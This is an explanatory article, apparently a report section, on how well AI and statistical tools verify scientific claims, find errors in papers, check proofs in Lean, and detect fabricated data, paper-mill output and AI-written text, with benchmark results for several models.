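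3. Coffee works by reducing inflammation. The study did not measure inflammation at all.

The right label is therefore "unsupported cause or mechanism". "Contradicted" would be wrong because the study does not show that coffee fails to prevent depression. The author could instead write that coffee drinkers were less likely to develop depression.

Models can find unsupported causal claims, but their success depends strongly on their instructions. In tests by Cai and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 0.16 with general instructions, 0.90 with one set of detailed instructions, and 0.31 with another. These scores probably come from about 30 sentences with such claims, so the exact numbers could easily shift in a larger test.

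The source can also mislead the checker. If the coffee study's abstract had included the claim that coffee "protects against" depression, a program that read only the abstract might accept it. The program would have to read the methods to find that nobody had assigned people to drink coffee.

### Where claim checking breaks down

Paywalls are the most obvious obstacle. RefVerifier searches open sources, so it may not be able to get the full text of a subscription-only article unless the user uploads a copy. It could use the abstract instead, with the risk just described. Publishers have access to their own paywalled articles but not necessarily to their competitors'.

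Many scientific statements also rest on more than one source. A program can't check "Most trials found no benefit" by reading a single trial. "No previous study has tested this in children" is even harder to check, because no passage in any paper could prove it. To check either claim, a tool would have to search the literature as a good systematic reviewer does, and then judge the quality of what it found.

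In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues had experts assess AI-written paragraphs from five broad fields. The results from automatic fact-checkers agreed only modestly with the experts' assessments, and the experts themselves struggled to agree on which statements were scientific claims worth checking. If experts disagree, a tool's score depends partly on whose answers the researchers used.

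General methods for detecting hallucinations did even worse on another test. In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 answers, in nine languages, by small, freely available models to questions about language-processing papers. They tried six detection methods, and most set-ups performed close to chance or below it. These detectors were not built specifically to check claims, as ScienceJudge was, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason to avoid using a general-purpose detector on scientific text.

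Retracted papers are another problem, because they still exist and still contain the same claims. *Continued use of retracted papers* counted 171,537 citations to retracted biomedical papers by August 2020, though many of these probably date from before the retraction. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology* found that about half the citations to a small group of fake papers from one journal came after the retraction. Other authors had cited one of the fakes 14 times, all after its retraction.

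Citing retracted papers is one of the easier problems to fix. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that compares the DOI of each cited work with a list of about 60,000 entries from Retraction Watch's database. But the list helps only if a journal has acted, and journals are often slow. Retraction Watch reported that, by February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers in which Topaz and colleagues found invented references.

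### A literature that contains fakes

Claim verification measures whether a statement agrees with its source, not whether it is true. For example, a paper mill might sell three studies that use made-up data to link a gene to lung cancer. A later author, who may be entirely honest, could then write that several studies have linked the gene to lung cancer, and cite all three. A perfect claim checker would label that sentence "supported", because the studies exist and report the link.

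More searching could make this worse. If the gene is obscure, the mill's papers may outnumber the genuine studies, and a program that looks for more evidence would find more fakes. Those papers also seem independent because they list different authors and appeared in different journals. The preprints on bixonimania would have given similar false support to a program that read only their titles, although one that read the methods could have found the admission that the paper was made up.

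Fake papers have already reached systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies and are highly influential in medicine. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identified 17 reviews, out of 299, that cited paper-mill articles at least three times. One of the 17 cited 13 paper-mill articles that journals have since retracted. Another was a source for a January 2023 US federal rule that added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. This does not show that the rule was wrong, since one contaminated review may have made no difference to it. But anyone who checked the rule's citation would have found a real, peer-reviewed review and had no obvious reason to check the studies it cited.

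The program in *sciwrite-lint* also downloads the cited papers where it can, checks their reference lists, and combines the results into a reliability score for each source. This could expose a fake paper with invented references. It would not catch fakes from a paper mill that cites real work accurately. It also goes only one step back, so it would miss a fake that the new paper relies on indirectly, through an honest review that cites it.

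## How well can tools find errors inside a paper?

To find mistakes in a paper's sums, proofs or conclusions, a tool has to compare parts of the paper, such as the abstract with the tables, each equation with the one before it, and the conclusion with the results. Language models have become much better at this since 2025. It is hard to say how much, because their scores range from under 10% to about 90%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers chose the errors and graded the answers.

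### Two ways to test an error finder

Researchers can plant errors in papers that seem sound, or they can collect papers whose errors have already come to light.

When researchers plant errors in papers, they know what a tool should find. They decide where each error goes and how serious it is, and they can use papers too recent to be in the models' training data. But the edits can look unnatural. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI papers. Human raters read 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% did not follow properly from the surrounding sentences. A tool could flag these for the poor fit alone, without assessing the science. Planted errors also reflect what the researchers think usually goes wrong. And a supposedly sound paper may already contain errors, so a tool that misses the planted error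 may have found a real one.

Testing tools on papers with known mistakes avoids the clumsy edits, but it only covers mistakes that somebody has already noticed. Authors who withdraw a preprint from arXiv usually leave a note, but it may say only that the paper has "some mistakes". Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, began with 6,018 papers withdrawn for serious errors and kept 1,225. They dropped most of the others because the notes were too vague. They also dropped errors that couldn't be found from the paper alone, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. About half of the remaining papers were in mathematics.

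A second collection, called SPOT, has 91 errors in 83 papers. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, took the errors from arXiv withdrawals and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers. They kept only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, which makes the list reliable. But people who invent results rarely admit it, so the collection probably covers honest mistakes better than deceit.

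In both kinds of test, someone also has to decide whether a tool's warning describes the right error. Human experts are expensive, so researchers often use another language model instead. Zhang and Abernethy let OpenAI's o3 list up to five problems per paper. It found the known error in 80% of the papers when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its answers, and in 50% when o3 graded them itself. They counted an error as found only if both graders agreed, which gave 48%.

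### What GPT-5 could do in late 2025

Two studies from late 2025 give quite different impressions of the same model. The first, *FLAWS*, is deliberately hard. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each planted errors in papers and then searched for their own errors, and the researchers discarded any that the model found. Only about 5% of GPT-5's errors survived this and the other filters.

Five models then searched the 713 altered papers and ranked up to ten suspicious passages in each. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1% of the papers, but its top choice was right in only 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the error in 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 19.8%. GPT-5 also found 31% of the errors it had planted itself, though it had missed all of them once before. The later success is partly due to more lenient final grading, but a model can also miss an error on one reading and find it on the next.

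In the second study, *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker that runs GPT-5 in two rounds. The first round lists objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations and invalid steps in a proof. The second removes false alarms and marks any mistake that might affect the paper's results or mislead a reader. The researchers checked 316 warnings by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written, and the checker found 60% of the errors. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on references to the wrong table or equation (54%). Unlike *FLAWS*, this test kept the easy errors, which probably accounts for much of the difference in results.

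Bianchi and colleagues then ran the checker on 2,500 published AI papers. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them and an average of 4.7 per paper. Most were minor. The checker's precision is high partly because nearly every paper has several small mistakes, so a warning about one is likely to be right.

An editor looking for papers with fatal flaws is looking for something much rarer. The checker marked a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the conference or journal. Suppose it marks 300 of 1,000 papers, and 20 of the 1,000 (a hypothetical number) have a flaw that invalidates the main result. Even if the checker catches all 20, only one in 15 of the marked papers would have a fatal flaw.

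### Dividing a paper into parts

The best published result on real errors comes from Google. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 errors from SPOT, all in the equations or proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) in a single pass through each paper. The Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

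Jayaram and colleagues list these figures beside the best score from the original SPOT study, 21.1%, but the comparison is misleading. The original grader accepted a warning only if it matched the answer key on both the error and its location. The new grader accepted any logically equivalent description, and a member of the team checked every grade. The 21.1% also covers all of SPOT, including 27 cases of duplicated or manipulated images. The model that scored 21.1%, o3, found none of those, even with four attempts. On equations and proofs, o3 found 63% of the errors in four attempts under the original grader. Models have improved since then, but by less than a jump from 21% to 90% suggests.

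The comparison between 55.2% and 89.7% is fairer because both results came from the same model, papers and grader. But the difference is only ten errors, and the test did not count false alarms.

A model misses errors in a single reading partly because it reasons by writing out intermediate steps and can write only a limited amount in one go. Checking a long proof line by line can exceed this limit, so the model accepts some steps without examining them.

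Jayaram and colleagues use an example to explain why running the same review several times and combining the results works badly. In their example, each run produces ten warnings and has a 10% chance of finding the one critical error. After ten runs, someone has to read about 100 warnings to find, on average, one that matters. If the runs are independent, there is also a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten miss the error. The runs may also focus on the same pages, leaving the rest poorly checked.

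The Paper Assistant Tool instead divides the work among several AI agents. One agent groups the paper's pages by theme, such as theory or experiments. Groups can overlap and can include pages that aren't next to each other. The agent also decides how much computing each group gets, with more for dense or difficult material, so a long proof might get far more than a page of definitions. Other agents then examine one group each, but can refer to the whole paper. A last agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to check that any papers or theorems they mention exist.

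In one paper on functional analysis, a branch of mathematics, the single reading missed a false claim about a class of functions. The tool constructed a counterexample showing that the paper's main theorem was false. In trials before two conferences, however, some authors reported that the tool had called correct arguments wrong.

### A test that includes clean papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far, because it measured both missed errors and false alarms and varied how serious the errors were. The test used 15 astrophysics preprints posted on one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints posted on one day in July, all newer than the tested models' training data.

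The researchers made one clean version of each paper and three versions with four planted errors each: a misrepresented citation, a wrong number, a mathematical error and a more general problem such as a contradiction. Across the three versions, each kind of error appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 planted errors in total.

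A subtle numerical error might change 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the tables. In a clear error, a paper reported speeding up a calculation 200 times, from 13 hours to 6 minutes, but 13 hours divided by 200 is about 4 minutes. In a blatant error, the abstract of a study of 14 dwarf galaxies gave the number as 140.

Eleven systems reviewed every version, and a twelfth reviewed only those in astrophysics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used on their own, each counted as two systems, one given a one-sentence request for a referee's report and the other given 978 lines of detailed instructions. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, also counted as two, one with short instructions and one with long. Three more were reviewing tools built by other groups. The last was the team's own tool, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with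 programs that check equations and arithmetic.

The table gives the share of planted errors found by Skepthical and by GPT-5.5 with the long instructions, which had the highest totals in both fields.

| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citations | 47% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
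| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| General problems | 82% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| All errors | 71% | 61% | 77% | 81% |

The choice of model mattered most. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. The gap was about as wide in machine learning. Two of the outside tools, both small open-weight models trained on reviews, found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

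Instructions also made a large difference. The long instructions raised Gemini's score from 12% to 37% in astrophysics and from 11% to 51% in machine learning. The same model found 55% of the SPOT errors in a single reading when Google's researchers asked for a detailed error report. A model that writes a general review may comment on the paper's importance and clarity but never check the algebra. A journal that only asks a chatbot to review a paper could therefore miss many errors that the model is able to find.

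The best systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, and most systems did better as the errors became more serious. General problems were an exception. In machine learning papers, the systems found an average of 71% of the subtle general problems but only 45% of the clear ones. The subtle ones were mostly typos and other surface errors, while the clear ones included methods that did not match the results and mentions of evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper. Missing evidence matters far more than a typo to anyone worried about false science.

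### How many of the warnings were wrong?

Skepthical also raised 106 warnings on the clean copies of the 15 astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and 99 on the clean copies of the machine-learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues judged only 3 of the astrophysics warnings and 4 of the machine-learning warnings to be clearly false. Most of the rest identified real faults in the original papers or were too ambiguous to judge.

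Skepthical's main advantage over a good model with good instructions is that it raises fewer false alarms. The team wrote a shorter, 471-word set of instructions that named the four kinds of error, with brief examples. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, and neither rate differed significantly from Skepthical's. But on clean papers, 17% of its warnings in astrophysics and 21% in machine learning were clearly false, compared with 3% and 4% of Skepthical's. Skepthical costs about $2.40 and takes 24 minutes per paper, while a single model costs around 50 cents and takes a minute or two.

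Even that advantage is uncertain. Warnings about mathematics were the least reliable and made up half of all false warnings. The team used Skepthical's own mathematics checker to decide which of these warnings were false, which may have favoured Skepthical. They used AI models to judge the general warnings, but the models often gave different answers, and no person checked them.

The detection scores are more reliable, because the graders had an answer key. For one paper, a member of the team graded every review without seeing the AI graders' decisions and agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the AI graders gave credit and the human did not. Still, 30 short papers from two fields are a small sample, and none of the systems used the newest models available by the end of 2026.

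### Misrepresented citations

The tools were most clearly weak in astrophysics, where the planted citation errors left the reference intact but changed what the paper said about it. One error turned a well-known upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays into a lower limit. Skepthical found 47% of these errors, and none of the other eleven systems found more than 27%. On average, the ten systems that worked reasonably well found only 24% of even the blatant citation errors.

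Most of the systems could check the claims only against what the model had learned in training. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers from arXiv but never did, even with the long instructions. Skepthical's program fetches the cited papers itself and gives them to a model along with the claim, so the check doesn't depend on the model choosing to download them.

In machine learning, three systems that weren't required to download sources found 58% to 60% of the citation errors, slightly more than Skepthical. A reader who knew the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 errors without opening the source, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this explains only about a quarter of the improvement over astrophysics. The rest seems to come from the models' better knowledge of machine-learning research. Most sciences are probably more like astrophysics,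 so a tool that relies on memory may perform better in tests on AI papers than at a chemistry journal.

Most of the claims that Skepthical missed were ones it had not selected for checking. It examines at most ten important statements per paper and then up to three more that look suspicious. Unlike the programs in the ScienceJudge contest, a tool that reads a whole paper has to select which of perhaps a hundred cited statements to check.

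### Checking the sums with software

Language models can make mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, so Skepthical gives some of this work to ordinary programs. To check numbers, two models from different companies each list the figures that should agree, such as a table's rows and its total. The tool keeps only the items on both lists, and fixed code does the calculation. To check an equation, one model translates it for a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas by exact rules, and a model from another company checks the translation. The algebra system then tests whether the two sides are equal. Another program checks the units, because an equation that adds a length to a time must be wrong.

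The number checks worked well. Skepthical's arithmetic section caught 27 of the 36 planted numerical errors that its astrophysics reviews identified. The mathematics section caught only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that the reviews identified, and models that had simply read the whole paper found most of the rest. Exact algebra can test a step once someone has isolated it, but it may not reveal a wrong starting equation if the paper derives everything else from that equation correctly.

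Claude Code gives a cleaner test of what software adds, because Zubeldia and colleagues could compare it with the same model working alone. With the long instructions, Claude Code wrote and ran short programs on the astrophysics papers. It detected 91% of numerical errors, up from 79% for the model alone, and 71% of mathematical errors, up from 55%. The programs made no clear difference on the machine learning papers, which had fewer equations. With the one-sentence request, Claude Code wrote no programs, although it could have.

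Different tools also find different errors. When checking citations and numbers in astrophysics, Skepthical and Claude Code found the same errors no more often than chance would predict. If that holds generally, a journal that ran both would find about 61% of the misrepresented citations, compared with 47% and 27% for each alone. Running a second tool is better than running the first one again, though someone would still have to read both sets of warnings.

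### "Clear errors" in nearly every article

Other models apply a much looser standard for what counts as an error. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the full text of articles from eight journals, on subjects from chemistry to the humanities, and asked them whether each article contained any "clear errors" in its methods. The models were told to leave out anything they were unsure of.

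Google's Gemma 3 27B answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did so for 58% to 95%, depending on the journal, and DeepSeek R1 70B for 58% to 86%. The answers varied much more by model than by journal, which is a bad sign because the models were given the same articles. Thelwall looked at the claims about 30 articles. Some were wrong, and others correctly identified trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complicated to settle.

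Thelwall's result seems to contradict that of Bianchi and colleagues, whose checker also reported mistakes in almost every paper but was usually right. However, Bianchi and colleagues asked for specific mistakes with a definite right answer, and ran a second round to remove false alarms. Thelwall's models were smaller, had one attempt and had to judge research methods, where experts often disagree about what counts as an error.

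According to the studies, a verdict of "contains errors" is nearly useless on its own. If a tool gives that verdict for 97% of articles, an editor learns almost nothing from it about any particular article. The editor needs to know which line is wrong, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians have a much stronger check, because they can write a proof in Lean, a formal language introduced in 2013, and have a computer check it. A part of Lean called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the basic assumptions of mathematics and theorems it has already checked. As Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean*, the kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, and users can export a proof and have a separate program check it again. It therefore doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician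 or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

Lean saves people a lot of checking. No mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". With Lean, people who have never met can each contribute part of a proof without having to trust one another's work.

The need for such checks became clear after OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 unsolved problems on October 6, 2026. Less than a day later, it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. OpenAI also revised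 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

A sign error is easy for a human reader to miss, but Lean catches it because a step with the wrong sign no longer follows from the one before. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes formal proof among mathematicians. The other 400 or so depended on human readers or on error finders like those above. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts in a day.

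A Lean file can also contain gaps. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will give a warning but let them build on it. They can also add their own assumptions, or use a command that relies on a much larger program than the kernel for part of the checking. These shortcuts are easy to search for. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the Italian website noze examined a release of ten results and found none of these shortcuts in the main files.

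It is harder to check that the theorem proved in Lean is the one in the paper's title. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone had to translate that statement from ordinary mathematical language, and Lean can't check the translation. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a correct proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although most readers would assume ordinary subtraction and expect −1.

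A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Lean would accept almost any claim about even prime numbers greater than 2, since no such numbers exist. In a theorem with a dozen conditions, two might contradict each other in a way that is much harder to see, and the theorem would then apply to nothing.

Language models increasingly do the translation. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates problems from ordinary language into Lean and writes proofs. A separate checker then verifies each proof step by step. If the model mistranslates the problem, the checker will still approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so a person has to check that the formal statement and every definition it uses match the original problem. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it takes someone who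 knows both Lean and the field.

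## Can a tool tell that data or experiments were invented?

Unlike a mathematical proof, which contains its own evidence, a report of an experiment only describes the evidence. Someone who never ran a trial could write that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 people, and the paper could still pass every check described so far.

Statistical tests can't confirm that data are real. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) points out that a vast number of datasets share any given set of averages, spreads and correlations, and only a tiny fraction could have come from a real measurement. Passing a test therefore shows only that the data resemble real data in the ways the test checks.

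### A trial with no patients

In November 2023 a group led by the Italian ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare showed in JAMA Ophthalmology that GPT-4 could make up a clinical trial in minutes. The invented trial compared two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), it had 160 male and 140 female participants, and one operation had better results than the other. A real trial with 77 participants found in 2010 that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years.

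Nature asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data. It looked plausible on the surface, but they found several problems when they checked it thoroughly. Some patients' names did not fit their recorded sex, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. The eye measurements before surgery also bore no relation to those afterwards, although in real patients the two are usually linked.

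Wilkinson was not very worried. In *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, he told Hanson that all the GPT-made datasets he had seen were "pretty poor", and that most data fraud is committed by "low-skill fabricators" who wouldn't know what to ask a model for. Andrea Taloni, a co-author of the study, replied that his team had used one simple prompt and that a real forger would keep correcting the data. Matthias Wjst argued in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, that credible trial data were much harder to make than Nature's coverage had suggested.

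Wjst later joined Taloni's group for a follow-up, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). The team had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies, and 103 of 304 statistical tests (34%) found signs of fabrication. The team then tried to produce data without such signs. In 12 new datasets, only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found any, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

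Eight of the 12 still failed, and other examiners might have caught more. But the model dates from 2024, and newer ones are much better at statistics. A statistician also has little to test in some kinds of data. *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability*, a case study of faking a master's thesis in health science, found it "surprisingly easy" to generate research data, especially qualitative data such as interviews.

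### What statistics can catch

Some tests need only the summary figures in a paper. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. The test can't tell an invented number from a typing error. With 100 or more people, it also doesn't work for averages reported to two decimal places, because every such average is possible.

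John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal Anaesthesia, developed a test for randomised trials. Chance decides which patients get which treatment, so the groups' average ages and weights at the start should differ about as much as chance predicts. Groups that are too alike or too different suggest something went wrong. The test is most powerful when applied to many trials by the same author. After Carlisle used it on one researcher's work in 2012, an investigation led to 172 retractions.

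The test gives much weaker evidence against a single trial. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied it to 568 trials on all medical subjects. About 26% had extreme results, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Allowing for authors who had confused the standard deviation with the standard error, two measures of spread, reduced this to 21%. The test also treats a patient's characteristics as unrelated, although heavier people, for example, tend to have higher blood pressure. When the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all the characteristics, 17% of trials had extreme results, and at 0.8 only 9% did.

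Even an extremely improbable result may not mean fraud. Carlisle's test prompted an investigation of PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, whose result had a probability below 1 in 10^21. The journal retracted the paper, but Carlisle lists it as the only one of his earlier discoveries of false data that did not come from deceit.

A newer test compares how widely patients' results vary in the treatment and control groups. Hujoel and Hujoel (2026), in *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials*, used it to flag 19 of 226 diabetes trials. In simulations, the test rarely flagged sound large trials unless many patients had dropped out. But it caught only about one in ten large trials in which a forger had replaced half of the treatment group's results.

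Tests on individual patients' records find far more false data than tests without them. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examined 526 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. Carlisle found false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of patient records, and in 2% of the rest. His test of the groups' starting characteristics had given no strong warning in 61 of the 73 trials with false data.

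Carlisle found copied blocks in one trial's 536-row spreadsheet only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. By then the journal had published the trial, after five revisions that he had edited. In another case, the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

Carlisle counted impossible values and wrong calculations as false data. These can be honest mistakes, so the 44% is not a rate of fraud. He judged 26% of the trials with spreadsheets to be fatally flawed, through lying or incompetence. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes these trials as fabricated, but incompetence could also explain the flaws.

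At first he requested spreadsheets only for trials that looked suspicious, but this accounts for little of the high rate. From 2019 the journal routinely requested them from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, including China, India and Egypt, and 59 of the 137 spreadsheets from that period (43%) had false data. The rate might have been different in other countries.

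All these trials also predate ChatGPT. The typical spreadsheet had about 4,500 cells, and a person making up that many numbers will be tempted to copy and paste. A language model can generate each number separately, so Carlisle's methods may work less well on AI-made data.

### Tables, images and paper mills

*TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) describes a detector for invented results tables in language-processing papers. The detector compares how predictable a table's numbers are with how predictable its headings are, because models imitate a table's layout better than real results. With a false-positive rate of about 5%, it caught 93% of papers made with GPT-4o, the model whose tables it had been trained on, but only 22% of those made with the newer GPT-5.2. If 20 of 1,000 submissions had tables invented by the newer model, the detector would catch about four of them and wrongly flag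 about 53 others. Three doctoral students who tried the same task on 50 tables did only moderately better than chance.

A duplicated image can be much stronger evidence, because the same photograph of cells can't show two different experiments. Carlisle notes that false results outside clinical trials usually come to light through duplicated figures or photographs, or through comparison with other studies. Specialised software can search for duplicates within a paper and among published images. General-purpose models have been poor at this, as o3's failure on the SPOT images showed. If a model generates a new image of cells, there may be no duplicate for the software to find.

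Screening for paper mills checks for features that mill papers share, such as recycled wording, formulaic titles and unlikely combinations of authors. Some older mill papers could be recognized by clumsy synonyms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, but a language model can reword a template without such mistakes. These features suggest only that a paper came from a mill, and an honest author's paper may have some of them if it follows a standard format.

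Trials with serious problems may not look unusual. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) examined 209 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*. Those with flaws serious enough for retraction were all single-centre trials and tended to have fewer authors, but the researchers could not otherwise reliably tell them apart from the rest.

### Did AI write it?

Journals can also screen for AI-written text, but how well these detectors work depends heavily on which models' text they were trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno (October 2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, using 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS before ChatGPT existed. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite the abstracts. They then trained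 detectors and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

Detectors trained on the same model version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. But nobody has examples of a new model's writing when it comes out, so the researchers also trained detectors only on the same company's earlier versions. These detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 newer versions. They caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta.

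A detector's age therefore matters less than which models have come out since it was trained. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version, but one trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by the much newer Qwen3.8. The difference seems to be largely due to vocabulary. The more two versions differed in word choice, the worse a detector trained on one did at catching text from the other.

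A journal could try to cover every version at once, but then it has to choose between false alarms and missed AI text.

| Detector | Human-written abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| One trained on Meta's earlier versions | About 1% | 96.2% |
| 23 detectors, one per version, where any warning counts | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram, a commercial detector | 0.02% | 79.8% |

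Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, so its warnings are good evidence of AI writing. A pass is much weaker evidence of human writing, because Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of rewrites, depending on the model. Pangram has since retired the version tested. Nakajima and Mizuno note that false alarms may be more common for non-native English speakers, whom detectors flagged more often in other studies. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that detectors are not yet suitable for high-stakes forensic use.

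Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not detect false science. The abstracts in this experiment still described real studies after a model reworded them. Such a detector would give the same warning about a chemist who uses a model to polish her English and a fraudster who uses one to invent an experiment, and it would miss a fraudster who writes his own prose.

AI help is also too common to be a useful sign of fraud. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that AI had modified at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Suppose 300 of 1,000 manuscripts contain AI-written text, and ten of those 300 report invented data. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag all 300, but 290 of them would report real data.

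### Real data, unsound conclusions

A test for invented data would pass many formulaic papers based on open health datasets, because their data are real and the arithmetic may be correct too. A popular source is NHANES, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, in which the US government interviews and examines thousands of Americans and publishes the results. An author can pick one factor, such as a vitamin, and one illness, report a link between them, and then write almost the same paper about another pair.

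The conclusions are often unsound because the author can try many pairs and report only those that seem linked. By the usual statistical standard, about 5% of unrelated pairs will look linked by chance. Someone who tests 200 unrelated pairs can therefore expect about ten false findings, and each could become a paper. A much stricter standard would remove most of them, but a reader who sees one paper can't tell how many pairs the author tried. NHANES also examines most people only once, so a link between low vitamin D and depression, for example, would not show which came first.

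Language models make this kind of paper easier to produce, because software can now turn a plain-English question into a finished analysis of NHANES data. The same software can help honest researchers, and someone who writes a formulaic paper may sincerely believe the result. These papers are easier to check than invented trials because the data is open. A reviewer can download the survey data, repeat the analysis and see whether the link holds under a stricter standard or appears in other years.

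### Evidence from outside the paper

In *BadScientist*, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in one setting and detected fabrication barely better than chance. The reviewers were 2025 models that saw only the papers, not any data or code. Newer models are better at finding planted errors, but an invented study may contain no errors, so a reviewer who suspects invention needs evidence that the research took place.

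Raw data is the most obvious thing to request, and journals are well placed to get it. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that the journal *Anaesthesia* requested patient records and analysis code for 68 submitted trials. It received records for 59 (87%) and code for 24 (35%). Six groups found errors in their own manuscripts after the request, and one withdrew its paper without sending data. Authors have less reason to cooperate after publication. Hujoel and Hujoel cite a survey of 619 published anaesthesiology trials in which only about 4% of authors provided patient data on request.

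The main difficulties are that checking takes skilled labour and that patients' privacy must be protected. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)* assessed fertility trials with the IPD Integrity Tool, a checklist of 31 items, 18 of which require individual patient data. *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, which examined Covid-19 trials, found such assessments feasible but says they require expertise and resources. Someone also has to investigate suspicious trials, and Carlisle reports that Anaesthesia had great difficulty getting universities and other employers to do so.

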